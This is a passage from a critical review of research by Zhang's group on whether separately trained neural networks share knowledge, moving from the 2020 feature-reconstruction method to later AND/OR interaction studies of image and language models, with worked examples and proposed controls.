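Adding g makes the network deeper, and a deeper network might do better regardless of what it shares with another. To guard against this, Liang and colleagues trained g without labels, then froze A, B and g and trained only the classifier on top, so g could not become extra layers trained for classification. They also fine-tuned the original networks further on the target pictures.

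These are sensible controls, but the last one was probably weak in the first refinement experiment. According to a footnote, both original networks already had almost zero training loss. Fine-tuning learns from errors on the training pictures, and there were hardly any left. Replacing the feature with a reconstruction creates new errors, so the later layers could start learning again. A fairer baseline would retrain B's later layers from scratch on B's original, frozen feature.

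Freezing g doesn't remove its effect either, because g is still a transformation that the original networks lack. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* handles the same problem with "self-stitch" baselines, in which a model's own feature passes through the added layer. The knowledge consistency paper includes nothing similar.

Training g doesn't use labels, but g learns to imitate the second network, B, which was trained on labels. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns from the outputs or features of a trained one (the teacher). Distillation can improve accuracy even when the teacher and the student have the same architecture, so some gain might appear here even if the discarded features were not noise.

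An experiment by Ren and colleagues makes this alternative more plausible. They replaced the original feature in the residual network with the output of their imitation network with seven ReLU layers, and accuracy rose. They had not checked whether a second network shared the parts they kept, so being easy to imitate was apparently enough to produce the gain. To show that sharing matters, researchers would have to discard an equally large part of the feature on some other basis, such as the directions that vary least, and get a smaller gain.

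### What pruning removes

When a network is compressed, the original is the natural reference, so there is no need to decide which network to trust. Liang and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 trained on the birds by deleting weights that matter little, then used the pruned network's feature to reconstruct the original's. The remainder, which could not be reconstructed, represents what the pruning lost. After they removed 93.3% of the parameters, the lost parts "looked like trivial features and noises". They also plotted the fall in accuracy against the variance of the remainder at different levels of pruning.

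This is probably the most natural use of the method, but judging by eye that a feature is trivial is a weak test. Training a classifier on the lost part alone would show whether it contains information about the species. The measure may also understate the loss. If pruning scrambles a feature but g can still rebuild it, the method counts the feature as kept, even though the pruned network's later layers may be unable to use it.

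Ren and colleagues provide some support for the idea that pruning mostly removes unimportant content. Pruning hardly changed the share of reliable features in a ResNet-32, and all seven compressed networks with listed accuracies were more accurate than their originals, one by four points. However, the networks were retrained after pruning, which may explain the improvement.

### Two explanations of distillation

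Born-again networks are trained in sequence. Each has the same architecture as the one before it and learns from both the labels and the previous network's outputs. Accuracy often improves from one generation to the next, and Liang and colleagues proposed that knowledge builds up as well. They trained a VGG-16 and four further generations on bird images, then used the feature of each of the first four networks to reconstruct the fifth network's feature. The part that could not be reconstructed, which they treat as the older network's blind spots, was smaller for later generations.

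The blind spots could well shrink without any build-up of knowledge. The fourth network taught the fifth directly, while the first is four steps away. If each generation copied the last and added a random change of the same size, unrelated to the earlier changes, the variance of the accumulated change, measured from the fifth network, would be four units for the first network, three for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth. The blind spots would then shrink steadily even though no network contained more knowledge than the one before.

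Running the reconstruction the other way would help distinguish the two explanations. If knowledge builds up, the newest feature should reconstruct the oldest well, but the oldest should reconstruct the newest badly. If the features drift randomly, both directions should be about equally hard.

In 2020, Zhang's group published another account of distillation, *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*. In it, Cheng, Rao and colleagues counted visual concepts instead of comparing features. A visual concept is a region of the picture that the feature depends on. To find these regions, they measured how much random noise each small square of the picture can take before the feature changes noticeably. A square counts as a visual concept if it tolerates clearly less noise than the average background square. They predicted that students would have more concepts on the object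 itself than networks trained only from labels, and would learn them closer to the same time and with fewer detours (concepts picked up early in training and later dropped).

Most of their results agree. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the student had 43.77 concepts on the bird, compared with 22.50 for a network of the same design trained from labels. But the teachers were pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while the networks trained from labels started from scratch. The student may therefore have benefited more from ImageNet than from distillation itself.

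Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. When the teacher also started from scratch, the student's count in the same layer was 29.57, so about two thirds of the advantage disappeared. On a set of mammal photographs, the student had slightly fewer concepts in that layer than the network trained from labels, 35.98 against 36.47. With ResNet-152 on birds, the student also had fewer concepts in all three layers tested, even with a pretrained teacher.

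Cheng and colleagues' concept count can show whether a network uses the bird or the background, which knowledge consistency cannot. But the count would not distinguish two networks that depend on the same wing and extract different information from it.

*Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), an extended version, adds tests on text and 3D shapes but narrows the claim mainly to distillation from a teacher's intermediate features. Zhang and colleagues argue that the teacher's final output carries "very little information on how the teacher encodes detailed features". The born-again networks in the knowledge consistency paper learned from such outputs. If this argument is right, one should be even more cautious about concluding that their blind spots shrank because knowledge passed from one network to the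 next.

### Later use of the method

Few researchers seem to have used knowledge consistency. Ren and colleagues built on it directly, but they belong to Zhang's group, and there appears to be no independent replication or detailed published criticism. Cheng and colleagues share an author with the original paper and address one of its questions, but they mention it only as related work.

Ren and colleagues extended the idea from two networks to three. They called a part of a network's feature reliable if both reference networks shared it. They required the shared parts to reconstruct one another linearly in every direction, which is a stricter test than one-way reconstruction. Using the same two reference networks throughout makes the scores easier to compare.

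Ren and colleagues then tested whether reliability predicts performance. They took 25 residual networks, trained on between 200 and 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, and described each by eight numbers, the amounts of reliable and unreliable content at four levels of complexity. A linear formula fitted to 20 of the networks predicted the accuracy of the other five with an average error of 2.73 points, while the accuracies ranged from 28.73% to 72.83%. They took this as evidence of a strong connection between the kinds of features in a network and its performance.

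But networks trained on more pictures had both more reliable features and higher accuracy. Predicting each network's published accuracy from the average accuracy of the other four trained on the same number of pictures gives an average error of only about 1.3 points, less than half the formula's. The number of training pictures alone could therefore account for the connection.

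## From shared features to shared interactions

Zhang's later work compares networks by their *interactions* instead of their features. An interaction is an effect on a network's output that comes from a particular set of input parts, such as words or image patches, acting together. The question is still whether separately trained networks have learned the same things, though several of the later papers don't cite the 2020 paper.

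*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang co-authored, states the link most clearly. It describes the 2020 method as a way of extracting shared knowledge, but objects that the method could not align features from different layers in one space for a fair comparison, and could not explain how well a network generalizes to inputs it was not trained on.

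The first objection also applies to different networks. Their features don't directly correspond, so Liang and colleagues had to train a reconstruction network for every pair. Comparing interactions doesn't require this step because both networks receive the same words or patches, which can serve as common labels.

### AND and OR interactions

To measure interactions, researchers mask parts of the input by replacing them with a neutral value and record the network's output, v. This is usually the log-odds of a chosen answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to it. The AND interaction of a set S of input parts is:

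I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the output when the network receives only the parts in T, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The alternating signs subtract the effects of smaller sets, leaving the effect that requires all of S.

Suppose the input has two words, a and b, and two networks give these outputs:

| Words shown | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
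| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The AND interaction of a and b is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7 in the first network and 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5 in the second. Both networks therefore encode the interaction with the same sign. A real example might be "raining cats and dogs", from *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). The four words together suggest heavy rain, and masking any one of them removes the effect.

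The *order* of an interaction is the number of input parts in it, so this one has order 4. Interaction order is unrelated to fuzziness order, which counts the non-linear steps in a reconstruction.

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one part of the set is present. In a film review, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to signal a negative opinion. The formula is similar, but it masks the parts in T and keeps the rest of the full set N:

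I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

If the output is 0 when neither word is present and 1 when either or both are, the OR interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. AND interactions alone can describe the same outputs just as exactly, with values of 1 for the first word, 1 for the second and −1 for the pair.

Researchers therefore must decide how much of the output to explain with each kind of interaction. The method splits the output v into v_and = 0.5v + γ and v_or = 0.5v − γ, with a separate adjustable number γ for each masked version of the input. It then chooses the γ values that minimize the total strength of all interactions, ignoring signs. In the film example, this selects the OR description, which has a total strength of 1, compared with 3 for the AND description.

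### What sparsity adds

A ten-word input has 1,023 non-empty subsets of words, and each subset can have an AND interaction and an OR interaction. Together with the output for the fully masked input, these interactions reproduce the network's output for all 1,024 masked versions. Zhang's group calls this universal matching and treats it as evidence that interactions faithfully explain the network. It is weak evidence by itself, because there are at least as many adjustable numbers as outputs to match, so the algebra works for any function, including one with random outputs.

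The more substantial claim is sparsity, which means that a few strong interactions nearly reproduce all the outputs. An earlier proof by Zhang's group needs three conditions, which Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*:

- Interactions above some order have no effect.
- The average output rises as the network receives more input parts.
- The rise with m′ parts is at least (m′/m)^p times the rise with m parts, for some positive constant p. If p is 2, for example, half the words must produce at least a quarter of the full rise.

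The first condition rules out the most complex interactions, so the proof assumes part of its conclusion. The 2024 layerwise study calls the proof partial, says it is hard to check whether a real network meets the conditions, and notes that the proof doesn't cover AND and OR interactions used together. The study counted interactions instead, and found about 22 strong ones per image on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 46 on CIFAR-10.

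They also acknowledge that masking can bias the results, because the masked areas themselves may cause a network to make mistakes. The measured interactions then depend partly on the neutral value.

### Extracting interactions that networks share

Chen and colleagues made the first direct attempt to find interactions common to several networks. They first showed that sparsity alone did not give stable results. They extracted interactions twice from the same BERT language model, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions between the two runs.

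The "only 21% overlap" that the paper reports is the highest of four results, and the lowest is 10.9%. With ten words, two random selections of 100 subsets would overlap by about 10% on average. However, 200 interactions per sentence is more than the 50 to 150 that Lou and colleagues describe as typical, so the selections probably included many weak interactions whose ranking is mostly noise. The strongest interactions may be more stable.

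The loss is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. The two runs must therefore have ended at equally good solutions or stopped before reaching a minimum. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the instability to local minima with similar losses.

Equally good solutions are easy to construct. Suppose the output is 0 with neither word, 1 with only one word and 2 with both. One description gives each word its own effect of 1. Another uses an AND interaction of 1 and an OR interaction of 1 for the pair. Both match the outputs exactly and have a total strength of 2, so their loss is the same. If one run produced the first description and another run produced the second, two identical networks would seem to share no interactions.

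To solve this problem, Chen and colleagues extract interactions from several networks jointly. For each set of input parts, the main term of their loss penalizes only the strongest interaction found in any of the networks. If two networks each have one interaction, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, this term is 0.7 when both interactions belong to the same set and 1.2 when they belong to different sets. A second, smaller penalty on all interactions keeps the result sparse. The method also gives the networks a common set of γ values and limits how far each network can depart from them.

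They tested three pairs:

- BERT-base and BERT-large, on the sentiment of film reviews
- LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, on predicting the next word of a document
- ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on telling the digit 3 from other digits

The joint method found more shared interactions than separate extraction. In one review, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under the joint method, compared with 16 under separate extraction.

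This improvement is hard to interpret because a loss that favours sharing will find more of it. Among the many valid descriptions of two networks, the joint loss selects ones that look alike. That is reasonable when the networks are alike, as in the example with equally good solutions, but it may exaggerate the similarity of networks that aren't. The 16 interactions found without the joint loss are better evidence of sharing. Applying the joint loss to a trained network and an untrained one would show how much sharing the loss can produce on its own, but Chen and colleagues don't report this control.

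They also suggest that there is probably "a set of ultimate interactions for a task" to which well-trained networks converge. They base this on the similarity between ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but both networks recognized the digit 3 with 100% accuracy, and similarity on such an easy task is weak evidence about harder ones.

### Why networks share simple interactions more

Chen and colleagues found that networks share low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. The joint loss can't fully explain this, because the layerwise study extracted interactions separately and found the same pattern. That study compared four image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three language models trained on film reviews. For each pair of networks and each order, it divided the number of interactions found in both by the number found in either.

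There are fewer possible low-order sets, which could make chance matches more common. Cheng and colleagues (2024) address this by noting that an input with n parts has as many sets of m parts as of n − m parts. Ten words, for example, form 45 pairs and 45 sets of eight.

This isn't a complete control, because the same paper reports that low-order interactions are stronger, so more of them should pass the threshold for counting. If each network has 30 of the 45 pairs, chosen at random, the expected overlap is 20 and the score is about 20/40, or 0.5. If each has only five of the 45 sets of eight, also chosen at random, the score is about 0.06. Low-order interactions could therefore score much higher even if the networks shared interactions only by chance.

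Noise also contributes. Chen and colleagues prove that if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², an interaction of order k has noise with variance 2^k σ². The standard deviation is 2σ for a pair of words and 16σ for a set of eight. Even if two networks have learned the same complex pattern, noise might hide it in one of them.

### Interactions and overfitting

Zhang's group then used interactions to study how training goes from useful learning to overfitting. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical account of how networks learn interactions in two phases. Networks mainly learn simple interactions in the first phase and increasingly complex ones in the second, which coincides with overfitting.

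In February 2025, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that generalizable interactions are most common at low orders and become steadily rarer as the order increases, whereas non-generalizable ones are most common at medium orders. Noise spread evenly over all sets should produce the second pattern, because ten parts form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. When the researchers added random noise to a trained network's weights, the new interactions followed this pattern. Their method can estimate how much of a network's total interaction strength belongs to each pattern, but they acknowledge that it can't determine whether a particular interaction generalizes.

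He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, which appeared in May 2025. They trained a second network only on the test set. An interaction in the original network counts as generalizable if it is also strong in the second network and has the same sign. By this measure, training has three phases:

1. The network loses many of the non-generalizable interactions that came from its random starting weights, and learns simple, generalizable ones.
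2. It learns more complex interactions that generalize less well. The test loss keeps falling, but more slowly.
3. It mainly learns complex, non-generalizable interactions. The gap between training loss and test loss grows, and the test loss may rise.

He and colleagues applied the test to image networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most cases, high-order interactions generalized less well. They say that their group's earlier experiments behind this claim were not rigorous enough, which is a fair criticism.

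The second network in their test may not learn every useful pattern in the test set, so they considered training several. But then they had to decide how many of those networks must contain an interaction for it to count as generalizable, and they concede that there is no clear boundary between generalizable and non-generalizable interactions. An interaction based on a misleading cue in both the training and test sets, such as the sea behind the gulls, would also count as generalizable.

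He and colleagues also removed the non-generalizable interactions from the networks' outputs and concluded that these interactions directly cause overfitting. However, the second network learned from the test labels, so its interactions on test pictures should mostly favour the right answers. Keeping only interactions with the same sign as the second network's will therefore tend to remove those that favour wrong answers. The "cleaned" AlexNet feature from 2020 has much the same problem, since its improvement could have come from the stronger network.

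### The 2026 study of language models

Lou and colleagues asked in June 2026 whether separately trained language models use the same interactions. The main text lists 15 open models, including BERT-large, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, and the appendix adds a sixteenth, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers compared selected pairs of models on 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

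For each prompt, they chose ten meaningful words, left the other words unchanged, and ran each model on all 1,024 versions made by masking some, all or none of the ten. They used the log-odds of one next token (a word or part of a word) as the output. They counted an interaction as shared if it was strong in both models and had the same sign.

One of their examples is an AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial", which raises the score of "variation" by 0.87. This is easy to understand as a phrase, but it is harder to see why "virtually" and "virginia" should jointly raise the score of "min".

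On average, models had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 non-shared ones. The shared interactions were stronger, had lower orders and were mostly positive. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 60.99% to 77.46% of the score on the financial texts. A caption in the paper describes this as "more than 2/3", which is wrong for the lower end of the range.

#### Could chance explain the overlap?

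Lou and colleagues extracted interactions from each model separately, so the circularity objection to Chen and colleagues' joint loss doesn't apply. But separate extraction brings back the instability that Chen and colleagues found, and Lou and colleagues don't report how many interactions two extractions from the same model would share. Some of the non-shared interactions may therefore come from the extraction procedure rather than from differences between the models.

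The study has no chance baseline either, but we can estimate one. In both reported extremes, each model has 80 interactions. Two random selections of 80 from the 2,046 possible interactions would have about three in common, and about half of those would have the same sign. If both models used only the 350 interactions of orders 1 to 3, about nine would be shared and have the same sign. A count of 22 is well above both estimates, but a count of 2 could easily be chance.

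The share of the score is harder to interpret because it compares net totals, in which positive and negative interactions cancel. If the shared interactions add up to 2, and the non-shared ones are 5 and −4, the formula gives 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, although the shared interactions have only 2 of the 11 units of total strength. Cancellation raises the figure even for arbitrary groups. If 80 interactions had equal strength and random signs, any ten of them would have only an eighth of the total strength, but by this formula they would supply about a third of the score on average. The published percentages are about twice that, so they probably reflect some real agreement, but much less than "two thirds of the score" suggests.

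#### Is the rest noise?

The paper describes non-shared interactions as behaving like noise because their positive and negative effects largely cancel. Some of this difference from shared interactions would appear anyway, because random effects cancel more when there are more of them. Two random effects of equal size have the same sign half the time, so on average 50% of their strength remains after cancellation. With 70 such effects, only about 10% remains.

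Requiring the same sign also makes shared interactions look more consistent. Suppose 60% of the interactions in each model are positive, and the signs in the two models are unrelated. Both signs will be positive in 36% of cases and negative in 16%, so 69% of the matches will be positive. A positive majority is likely because Lou and colleagues selected the token with the best combined rank in the two models. The results therefore mostly concern predictions that both models rank highly, and don't show what happens when their predictions differ.

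#### Do better models share more?

Lou and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be converging on common interactions, but the evidence is thin. Two of the "weaker" models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, not to predict the next token. Their low similarity to the other models may reflect this difference in training. One of the advanced models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is a version of a LLaMA model, so its agreement with LLaMA3-8B doesn't show that independently trained models converge.

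The researchers call the work preliminary. They acknowledge that they studied single tokens, not long answers or reasoning, and didn't test larger models or closed frontier models. The largest model they name has 14 billion parameters, so "advanced" here means only better than the older and smaller models in the study.

### How the comparison changed

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Part of a layer's feature | A set of words in an AND or OR relation |
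| Test of agreement | One network's feature can reconstruct it from the other's | It is strong in both models, with the same sign |
| Treated as noise | The remainder that can't be reconstructed | Interactions found in only one model, especially if they cancel |

Interactions are easier to inspect than the 2020 features because a researcher can count them and see which words each one contains, which was not possible before. But the newer method covers only about ten input parts and one output at a time. Both methods assume that what networks share is more reliable than what they don't. All the interaction studies described here come from Zhang's group.

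The two methods can also give different results for the same pair of networks. Interactions depend only on how the output changes when parts of the input are masked, so two networks that give the same output for every masked input have the same interactions under the same choice of γ, even if neither network's features can reconstruct the other's. Conversely, two networks could have identical features in a middle layer, but a feature might raise the score of an answer in one and lower it in the other. The 2020 method would find perfect consistency in that layer, while the interactions that depend on the feature would have opposite signs.
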